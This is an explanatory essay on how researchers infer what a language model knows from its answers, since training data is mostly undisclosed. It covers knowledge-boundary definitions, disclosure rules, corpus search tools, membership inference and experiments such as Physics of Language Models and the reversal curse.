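# Judging What a Language Model Knows from Its Answers Instead of Its Training Data

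## What it means for a model to know an answer

A language model's knowledge boundary separates what the model knows from what it does not. The boundary matters because a model will usually give a fluent answer to a question beyond it, and a reader cannot easily tell that answer from a correct one. Researchers can seldom inspect a model's training data, so they ask the model questions and infer what it knows from how often it answers correctly. How good that inference is depends partly on what "know" means for a language model, and researchers have used the word in several conflicting senses.

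### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A neural network computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters.

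Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand, but the network can better predict the last words of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" if its parameters contain some information about who wrote the book. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions and suitable replies, which makes it much better at answering questions.

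A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so when a model answers a question with no other help, whatever made the answer possible was either in the parameters or in the wording of the question.

The model builds its answer one token at a time. Given a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it might pick "Charles", add that to the text, and then find "Darwin" the most probable continuation. There are different ways to pick. Greedy decoding, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define it, always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. It turns each probability $p_i$ into

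$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$, if the four words above were the only candidates, "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. With sampling, a model can get a question right on one draw and wrong on the next, so many researchers ask the same question several times and count how often the model is right.

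The questions are mostly closed-book, meaning that the model must answer factual questions without documents, search or other tools. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student taking an exam without books. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer trained Google's T5 models to answer trivia questions from the question alone. On the TriviaQA collection, the score rose from 29.1 per cent for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1 per cent for one with 11 billion.

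### One fact, three things to ask about it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. If a model gets this wrong, we would like to know whether the training text contained the fact, whether the parameters hold it, and whether the model can answer correctly when asked. Any of these can be true without the others.

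The training text may have mentioned Oasis's first gig without the model learning anything usable from it. As Roberts and colleagues point out, the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. The model may also have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig but not who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. The Boardwalk was in Manchester, so a model that had learned nothing about the gig could name the city's best-known band of the 1990s and be right.

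An early experiment shows that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to give it when asked. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested BERT, a Google model trained partly on English Wikipedia, on people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. Each fact came with a supporting passage from Wikipedia, so BERT had very probably been trained on it, yet the larger version of BERT got 10.5 per cent of them right. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that even when BERT was right, it might have learned which names and places tend to occur together without learning from the sentence that links them.

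### Models as stores of facts

That experiment belonged to a line of work that treated language models as possible replacements for databases. The test, LAMA, consisted of sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues defined a model as knowing a fact if it can correctly fill the gap in a sentence that expresses the fact. They wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each kind of relation. They found that other patterns sometimes worked better and sometimes worse, so they concluded that the test measured a lower bound on what the models knew.

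Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound. A model may have learned a fact from sentences worded very differently from the experimenter's prompt, so a wrong answer may be due to the prompt. BERT's top answer for the blank at the end of "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but it changed to Microsoft, the correct answer, when they replaced "developed" with "created". For religious affiliation, replacing "is affiliated with the ... religion" with "who converted to ..." raised accuracy by 60 percentage points.

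They collected prompts from Wikipedia sentences and from automatic paraphrases, up to 40 per relation from each source. The smaller BERT model scored 31.1 per cent with the handwritten prompts, 34.1 per cent with the best single prompt per relation, and 39.6 per cent when they combined the predictions from many prompts with learned weights. It scored 52.6 per cent when a fact counted if any prompt produced the right answer. *AutoPrompt* (2020) searched for effective prompts automatically and also treated prompting as giving a lower bound on what a model knows.

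The 52.6 per cent may include lucky guesses. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0 per cent on this test, and each additional prompt is another chance to hit the right word by luck. A correct answer supports a lower bound on knowledge only if the model got it from knowledge rather than luck. So using one prompt probably undercounts what the model knows, while counting a success on any of dozens of prompts may overcount it, by an amount that is hard to determine.

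### Three boundaries and four kinds of knowledge

If a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, a definition of knowing has to state which wordings count. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* that people can express one piece of knowledge in a nearly infinite number of ways, while a tester can try only a few. On a set of facts with several phrasings each, Meta's LLaMA2 got 34.43 per cent right with one phrasing picked at random and 54.78 per cent when a right answer to any of the available phrasings counted. It reached 71.36 per cent with an automatic search that altered the prompt to make the right answer more probable and penalized changes in meaning.

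Such a search might lead the model to an answer it doesn't know. To check this, Yin and colleagues ran the search on a set of false facts. It produced the false answer 3.41 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 3.30 per cent from trying the available phrasings. This is only partly reassuring, because a false answer has to compete with a true one that the model may know, so it should be harder to elicit by accident than a true answer.

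The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) extends this scheme to three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward knowledge boundary encloses what a model gets right under every phrasing that someone has tested. The parametric knowledge boundary encloses everything the model's parameters hold, in the sense that at least one possible phrasing would get the model to produce it. The universal knowledge boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer.

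Let $k$ be a piece of knowledge, $\mathcal{K}$ the set of all such pieces, and $Q_k$ the set of all question-and-answer pairs $(q, a)$ that express $k$. A tester tries a subset $\hat{Q}_k$ of these pairs and chooses a threshold $\epsilon$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ with probability $P_\theta(a \mid q)$. The boundaries separate four types of knowledge.

Prompt-agnostic known knowledge is the robust kind. The model passes the threshold on every tested phrasing:

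$$K_{\text{PAK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : \forall (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon\}$$

Prompt-sensitive known knowledge lies between the outward and parametric boundaries. Some possible phrasing works, whether or not anyone has tried it, and at least one tested phrasing fails:

$$K_{\text{PSK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : (\exists (q,a) \in Q_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon) \wedge (\exists (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon)\}$$

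Model-specific unknown knowledge is knowledge that people have and this model lacks. No possible phrasing works:

$$K_{\text{MSU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : \forall (q,a) \in Q_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon\}$$

Model-agnostic unknown knowledge is what no human knows either, so that no question with an established answer exists:

$$K_{\text{MAU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : Q_k = \emptyset\}$$

(This last formula sits awkwardly with the rest, since the survey also defines $\mathcal{K}$ as what humans know. The intention is clear enough, and nothing about testing a model on facts with known answers turns on it.)

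Suppose a model names the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis but cannot name Oasis when asked about the club. Under these definitions, the fact is prompt-sensitive, assuming that the two questions express one fact. A tester who treated them as two separate facts would record one as known and leave the other in doubt, even though the model had not changed.

### Why only the outward boundary is observable

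The difference between $Q_k$ and $\hat{Q}_k$ affects what a tester can find out. The outward boundary refers only to phrasings that someone has tried, so a tester can determine it by trying them. The parametric boundary refers to all possible phrasings. One correct answer, unless it was a lucky guess, shows that a fact is inside this boundary, but no number of wrong answers can show that the fact is outside it, because an untried phrasing might work.

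The outward boundary also depends on the test. When a tester adds a phrasing, the set of robustly known facts can only shrink or stay the same, because the model must pass every phrasing, while the set of facts with at least one success can only grow or stay the same. Two careful teams with different question lists could therefore draw different outward boundaries for the same model and both be correct.

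Recent work mostly accepts this and holds the questioning procedure fixed. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) defines an "extractable knowledge frontier" as all the distinct, valid statements that one fixed questioning procedure could draw from a model with unlimited effort. In practice, the procedure stops after 15 rounds, or sooner if it yields few or no new statements. Calderon and colleagues try to get closer to the parametric boundary by testing the model under the most favourable conditions they can. They show it a source passage cut off just before the answer and ask it either to complete the passage or to answer a direct question about it. They count a fact as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks, and as known only if it is right more than half the time on all four of their ordinary questions, two in each direction. They acknowledge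 that both tasks may still miss some encoded facts.

Some direct evidence suggests that the gap between the two boundaries is real. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a model recall facts reliably by rewarding its own rare correct answers, without adding new facts. The instructions around a question also matter. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. This changed, by as much as 16 percentage points, the share of questions that Meta's Llama-3-8B either answered correctly or rightly declined to answer. They say that using a single prompt confounds stored knowledge with instruction following.

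### From "knowledge" to "questions"

Someone training a model to admit ignorance has to decide what the model knows before these questions are settled. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) wanted models to answer the questions they know and say "I don't know" to the rest, so they had to sort thousands of questions into known and unknown for one particular model. They named two obstacles to doing this directly: most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, and even a model that fits its training data perfectly may be unable to use what it has learned to answer a factual question.

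They responded by asking whether the model can answer a certain question correctly, rather than whether it possesses a fact. They called this external approximation, which means estimating what the model knows from its visible answers, without access to its training data or internal workings. In the most widely adopted version, a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly in a large enough share of repeated attempts.

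For their purpose this seems a sensible trade-off, because a model should decline a question it will get wrong, and it hardly matters to the user whether the model lacks the fact or just can't retrieve it. But the resulting label is narrow, because the repeated attempts all use the same wording. $\hat{Q}_k$ therefore has a single member, and a question that passes may still express prompt-sensitive knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

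The approximation also depends on assumptions about wrong answers. Yang and colleagues distinguish model knowledge, what a particular model has learned, from world knowledge, what people generally accept as fact. If a model learned from its training text that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president, that answer would match its model knowledge, but the test would count the question as unknown. They assume that on general trivia a wrong answer is more often an invention than a false belief, and that models do not ordinarily hide answers they know. They call the method "far from perfect" and ask for better ones. It was still in use in November 2026, when Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, sorted 791,060 facts in Arabic and English by the share of correct answers in eight attempts at each question.

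## Why the training data is seldom available to check

Yang and colleagues judged models by their answers partly because they could not see the training data. A tester who has the data can search it for the information a question needs. The training-data boundary separates the questions whose information is in the data from the rest. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) put a question inside the boundary if a training document directly contains the necessary information, and they expect the model to say "I don't know" to every other question.

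A tester needs the full training text to draw this boundary. The tester also needs an index, since nobody can read trillions of tokens for each question, and a rule for deciding when a document contains the answer. The rule is hard to write because a web page containing the words "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" might be about the band's first gig or a seaside hotel. Kusuma and colleagues have a language model read each candidate document and judge whether it contains what the question needs. They leave out facts that a model would have to piece together from several documents.

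### The opacity argument

The case against relying on this boundary is short:

1. The training-data boundary depends on what was in a model's training text.
2. Outsiders cannot search the training text of most models.
3. Nothing else that outsiders can observe reliably shows whether a particular piece of information was in that text.
4. So outsiders cannot draw the training-data boundary for most models.

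The first premise is true by definition, and the conclusion follows if the other two are true. Whether outsiders can search the text depends on what companies publish, which could change because of a new law or a company's own decision. Whether another method could replace a search is a technical question with its own research field. The argument applies only to outsiders, since a company such as OpenAI can presumably search its own data.

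### What the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer could make public. The companies averaged 31 per cent on the twelve items about how they acquired their data. They averaged 15 per cent on the five items about the data itself, which cover its size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Eight companies scored zero on those five items, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. On data acquisition, Google scored 33 per cent, Anthropic 25, OpenAI 8, and Mistral and xAI zero.

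Companies that let anyone download a model's parameters don't necessarily publish its training data. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released the parameters of their models in the index, but each earned only one point out of five on data properties, for stating how much data it used.

Even these scores overstate how much of the training data outside researchers can check. Wan and colleagues mostly asked for the five largest sources of each kind, and a company can earn the point for access by letting in one third party. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that other researchers can look anything up.

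One suggested reason is that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, which seems plausible given that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But IBM got full marks on both sets of data questions, so the lawsuits don't force companies to stay silent.

### What the law makes them disclose

Since the index came out, the European Union has begun to enforce a disclosure rule. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page form with sections on the model,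 its data sources (including crawled websites, user data and synthetic data) and how the data was processed. According to Kieran Maynard, who compiles the completed forms into a dataset, they give a broad size band, the date when collection stopped, and yes-or-no answers about categories of source for each type of data, such as text or images.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for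 information*).

The approach of enforcement seems to have prompted some companies to publish summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission's powers began, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. Maynard has also found summaries from Google, Meta and Microsoft. But AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the lab could not find a required summary.

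None of this gives testers the training text. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the Commission will not check the contents of the data itself. Companies can also fill in the summary template badly. Blankvoort and colleagues found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that closely followed the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the official summary. In response to the question about whether the developer used public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

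California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reads OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as an attempt to satisfy the statute while revealing nothing about individual datasets. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed only that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, warns that many people who want AI governed in the public interest may not realize how limited such mandates are.

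### Why a list of sources cannot settle one fact

Suppose a developer discloses that it crawled the web until March and also used Wikipedia. We still couldn't tell whether the model saw a statement that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. The crawler may have missed the fan page that describes the gig, a quality filter may have removed the page, or the developer may have trained on only a sample of what was left. To check, we would need the final training text, which a list of sources doesn't provide.

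A list of sources can still help show that a fact was in the training data. If a developer used all of Wikipedia, the data very probably included any fact that Wikipedia has stated prominently for years. But a list of broad sources cannot show that a fact was absent, because a web crawl might contain almost anything. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to find questions that a model should decline.

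The date when data collection stopped is more useful, because a model cannot have read about events after that date. Yang and colleagues used this idea to build a set of 1,000 questions that their models should not be able to answer, all about scientific literature published in 2023, and tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on it. According to Meta's documentation, Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, but some of the data for later tuning runs up to July 2023. The tuning data is unlikely to have covered those papers, but a tester who used only the pretraining date would have had the wrong cutoff.

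### Facts that arrive after pretraining

As the Llama 2 dates show, a model can also learn facts after pretraining. Developers train it further on example conversations, text they commission from people, and sometimes what users have typed into their products. Any of these can contain a fact that the pretraining text lacked. Someone who searched only the pretraining text could therefore place a question outside the boundary even though the model had been trained on the answer.

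Synthetic text, which another model has written, makes training data harder to search. A tester can search this text if the developer publishes it, but otherwise cannot rebuild it from public sources. Its facts came from whatever the other model had learned, and that model's training data may be secret too.

A similar problem arises when one developer builds on another's model. The Polish project SpeakLeash published a summary for its Bielik model, which Blankvoort and colleagues graded B+ for transparency. But Bielik is a modified version of a model from Mistral, which scored zero on both sets of data questions in the transparency index. Even if SpeakLeash documents its own additions carefully, much of what Bielik knows may come from text that only Mistral can identify.

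Reinforcement learning could in principle add facts that no training document states. If a model guesses an answer and the grader rewards it for matching an answer key, the training makes the model more likely to give that answer. A complete search for the source of a fact would therefore have to cover the answer keys as well as the documents.

### Models whose data anyone can search

Outsiders can search the training text of a few models. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 so that researchers could study how training shapes a model. The largest has 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each model on roughly 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text.

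The Allen Institute for AI published training data on a much larger scale when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The release included a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, the mix of about 5.9 trillion drawn from it for pretraining, and the data for the later stages. Researchers can therefore search what the model saw after pretraining as well as during it.

Searching trillions of tokens sounds slow, but it doesn't have to be. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count the occurrences of a phrase of any length in a fraction of a second. The index is a suffix array. Imagine writing down every position in the corpus and sorting the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "first gig at the Boardwalk" begins then sit next to each other in the sorted list. To find the start of that block, the program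 looks at the middle of the list, works out whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, throws away the wrong half and repeats. It finds the end of the block in the same way. If the block starts at place $l$ and ends just before place $r$, the phrase occurs

$$\text{count} = r - l$$

times. Each search takes about $\log_2 N$ steps for a corpus of $N$ tokens, so 5 trillion tokens need only about 43. The price is storage, at around 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for the whole index.

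OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer. It finds long stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. For one of the Olmo 2 models, it searched 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from the later training stages. Its developers warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer. The model may have learned the same thing elsewhere.

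Both tools match exact strings, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. A page reporting that Liam Gallagher's band made its debut at the Boardwalk answers our question without using the word "Oasis". Searching by meaning can find some of these pages. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Kusuma and colleagues used both kinds of search on Pythia's data to build a benchmark, and found that searching by meaning took about ten times as long as matching strings.

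Outsiders can search the training text of Pythia and Olmo, but not that of the models most people use. Researchers can learn a lot from the open models, though it is hard to know how much applies to a closed model that is larger and was trained on different text.

### Inferring the training text from the model's behaviour

If developers won't publish the text, perhaps the model gives it away. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the average loss is

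$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss on $x$ is some evidence that the model was trained on $x$. But the loss may also be low because $x$ is easy to predict. A model will assign a high probability to an ordinary sentence about the weather whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

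Stronger methods try to correct for this. The likelihood ratio attack trains many reference models, some with $x$ in their data and some without, and records how well each one predicts $x$. If $s$ is the score of the model under test and $D$ is its training data, the attack computes

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \in D)}{p(s \mid x \notin D)}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model trained on $x$.

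In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this attack at a scale that earlier researchers had mostly avoided because it takes so much computation. They used models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but not by much. In realistic conditions, it gave a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. Many verdicts on individual texts were also so sensitive to the randomness of training that they were statistically no different from coin flips.

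Attacks that need no reference models do worse. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several on the Pythia models, where they could check the results against the actual training data, and found that most barely beat guessing. Some attacks had looked better in earlier work because the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date.

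An outsider studying a leading closed model is worse off than Hayes and colleagues were. Reference models should resemble the model under test, but nobody outside the company knows that model's data mix or could afford to train dozens of similar models. Many companies also do not show users the token probabilities that these attacks require.

The evidence can be much stronger for text that a model has memorized. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the book's text was in the training data. But few texts are copied around the web as much as Harry Potter, and the facts that a tester is most unsure about tend to be in texts that are copied less.

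### Detecting a text is not detecting a fact

Even a much better membership inference attack would test for a particular passage, which the tester must already have, rather than for a fact. A reliable positive result for a passage that states the fact would show that the fact was in the training data, but a negative result would show very little, because the model might have read the same fact in a thousand other passages, including many the tester has never seen.

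The tester could try many passages, but each one adds another chance of error. Suppose an attack wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen passages, and a tester tries 100 passages that all state a fact the model never saw. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the passages the model did see.

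So I don't think membership inference rescues the training-data boundary for closed models.

 

### Would full disclosure solve the problem?

One might object that the problem is just corporate secrecy. If every developer published its training data, testers could index it and look up the answers, and they wouldn't need to infer anything from a model's output.

The reply is right about the secrecy. Olmo shows that a developer can publish trillions of tokens, and infini-gram shows that searching at that scale is practical. Full disclosure would also let researchers distinguish a model that never saw a fact from one that saw it but fails to produce it, which they can't do from answers alone. A developer would want to know which, because more data might help the first model but probably not the second.

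Even with access to the training data, a tester would need a rule for what counts as containing the answer. One document might give the date of a gig and another might name the band that played that night, with neither stating the whole fact. Ten pages might name the wrong band and one the right one. Absence would also be hard to prove, because a search could miss a fact stated in words that nobody thought to look for.

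The more serious problem is that a boundary drawn from the training data would be in the wrong place for many purposes. A model can fail to answer questions about text it has fitted perfectly, which was the other obstacle Yang and colleagues named. It can also work out or guess an answer it never saw. Someone who wants a model to decline the questions it will get wrong would therefore have to ask it the questions, even with all the training data available.

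## How a model can reproduce a text and still fail to answer from it

The second obstacle that Yang and colleagues named sounds unlikely, because a person who can recite a biography can normally answer questions about it. To find out whether a language model can, researchers need to know exactly what was in its training text. If an ordinary model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have used a biography, or it may have seen the same question and its answer on a quiz site. If it answers incorrectly, the biography may never have been in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by generating all of the training text themselves.

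### A hundred thousand invented people

The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program chose the first five attributes at random, and the employer determined the sixth. A person's university therefore can't be guessed from her birthday, and general knowledge is little help. Each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order, and the program picked a template for each sentence from about 50 options. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to mention Princeton, MIT, communications, Meta and Menlo Park.

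They first trained a small model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies. After 540 passes through the text, it could predict the first token of an attribute from the words before it more than 99 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught it what a question looks like and what kind of answer to give. Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half. The model had memorized these people's biographies but had never seen questions about them.

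The model could learn the answers for the first half almost perfectly. On the other half, it averaged 9.7 per cent.

Even 9.7 per cent overstates how much the model could retrieve. Because 13.7 per cent of the companies are in New York, always answering "New York" gets about that share of work cities right. For each of the other five attributes, always giving the most common answer is right about 1 per cent of the time or less, so guessing averages a little under 3 per cent across all six attributes. The model got 33 per cent of birth dates right, which contributes 5.5 of the 9.7 points, and birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the person's name. If the model did no better than guessing on work cities, it averaged about 3 per cent on the remaining four attributes.

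Allen-Zhu and Li found that neither a larger model nor more training helped, even with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the text. To check whether fine-tuning had erased what the model had memorized, they also tried a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small number of new ones, but accuracy rose only slightly.

### Five versions of the same life

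What did help was changing the text. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies with the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled. They kept the model and the training settings the same, and accuracy rose from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent. They also tried rewording and shuffling separately:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the test half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
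| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| One biography in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about the other people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

The last row comes from a different training schedule, in which the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving the questions for fine-tuning. The model could then answer 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The researchers compare this to a student who prepares for an exam with past papers. The model first learned the facts from the questions, and only later connected them with the biographies. The mix contained four question entries for every biography, which is very different from an ordinary web crawl.

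### Where the model keeps a fact

The model that scored 9.7 per cent had clearly stored something, since it could recite the biographies. To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. If $h$ is the list of numbers at one position, a linear probe gives every possible answer $a$ a score and picks the highest:

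$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \,(w_a \cdot h + b_a)$$

A purely linear probe learns only the weights $w_a$ and $b_a$. (Their probe also slightly adjusted the model's input layer.) Such a simple classifier can succeed only if the information is already easy to read from $h$.

They placed probes at the points in a biography just before each attribute. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first of these points, when the model had seen little more than the person's name. In the model trained on one version, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

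This happens because the model is trained only to predict the next token, and in a text that never changes, every earlier word is a usable clue. It can learn that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, without ever linking Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. A question that contains only her name then lacks most of those clues. When the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has only the name to predict it from.

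A second kind of probe used only the person's name, without the biography. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. The experiment shows directly that varied text causes better answers. The evidence that varied text does this by attaching facts to names is less direct because it is a correlation, but I know of no other explanation that fits the probe results as well.

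By the definitions in the first section, Anya's employer is still inside the model's parametric boundary, because some prompt would lead the model to produce it. If a tester typed in the first four sentences of her biography and the start of the fifth, the model would very probably continue with "Meta". Calderon and colleagues, who test models on passages cut off in this way, would probably count the fact as encoded.

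### Facts the model can retrieve but not use

The companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), on knowledge manipulation, starts with models that can already recall facts from their training data. After training on five shuffled biographies per person, they could give birth dates almost perfectly and the correct major 98 per cent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions that require one step beyond recall.

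One question was whether a person was born in an even month. Although there are only twelve months to classify, after training on examples about 10,000 people, the model was right 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It took examples about 50,000 people to reach 95.3 per cent. Comparisons were harder. Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary rank, and the question was whether one person's major ranked above another's. With 50,000 people in the training set, the model was right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for guessing.

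The model made the same comparison correctly 99.6 per cent of the time when it wrote down the two majors before answering. Writing out intermediate steps is known as chain of thought, and many current models do it by default, so this failure probably matters less than it did in 2023. It still matters to a tester who forces a model to answer in a single word.

Allen-Zhu and Li found it harder to fix the model's failure to recall a name from a person's attributes. Every biography began with the name. Even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name, accuracy was close to zero. Rewording the biographies, shuffling their sentences and mixing questions into pretraining made no difference. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name.

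Chain of thought is less useful here because there is often no intermediate step to write down. The Bible is an exception, because GPT-4 could find the verse before a given one by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online have numbers on both sides of each verse. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers, and GPT-4 could give the sentence after a given one 65.9 per cent of the time but the sentence before it only 0.8 per cent of the time.

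### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and the description in the same order.

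When the description came first in training, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description 50.0 per cent of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively. On reversed questions that asked for a name, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

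GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the models do not lack the logic. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to predict B from A without preparing the model to predict A from B.

When asked about real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated each relationship in one order or both, and its developers may have trained it to avoid some questions about private individuals.

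A reversed question is also not always a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) uses "reversal curse" only for cases where the original fact supports the reversed one. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" qualifies because only one person fits the description, but "Valentina Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" doesn't, since a model that answered "Tereshkova" to every question about cosmonauts would be making a mistake.

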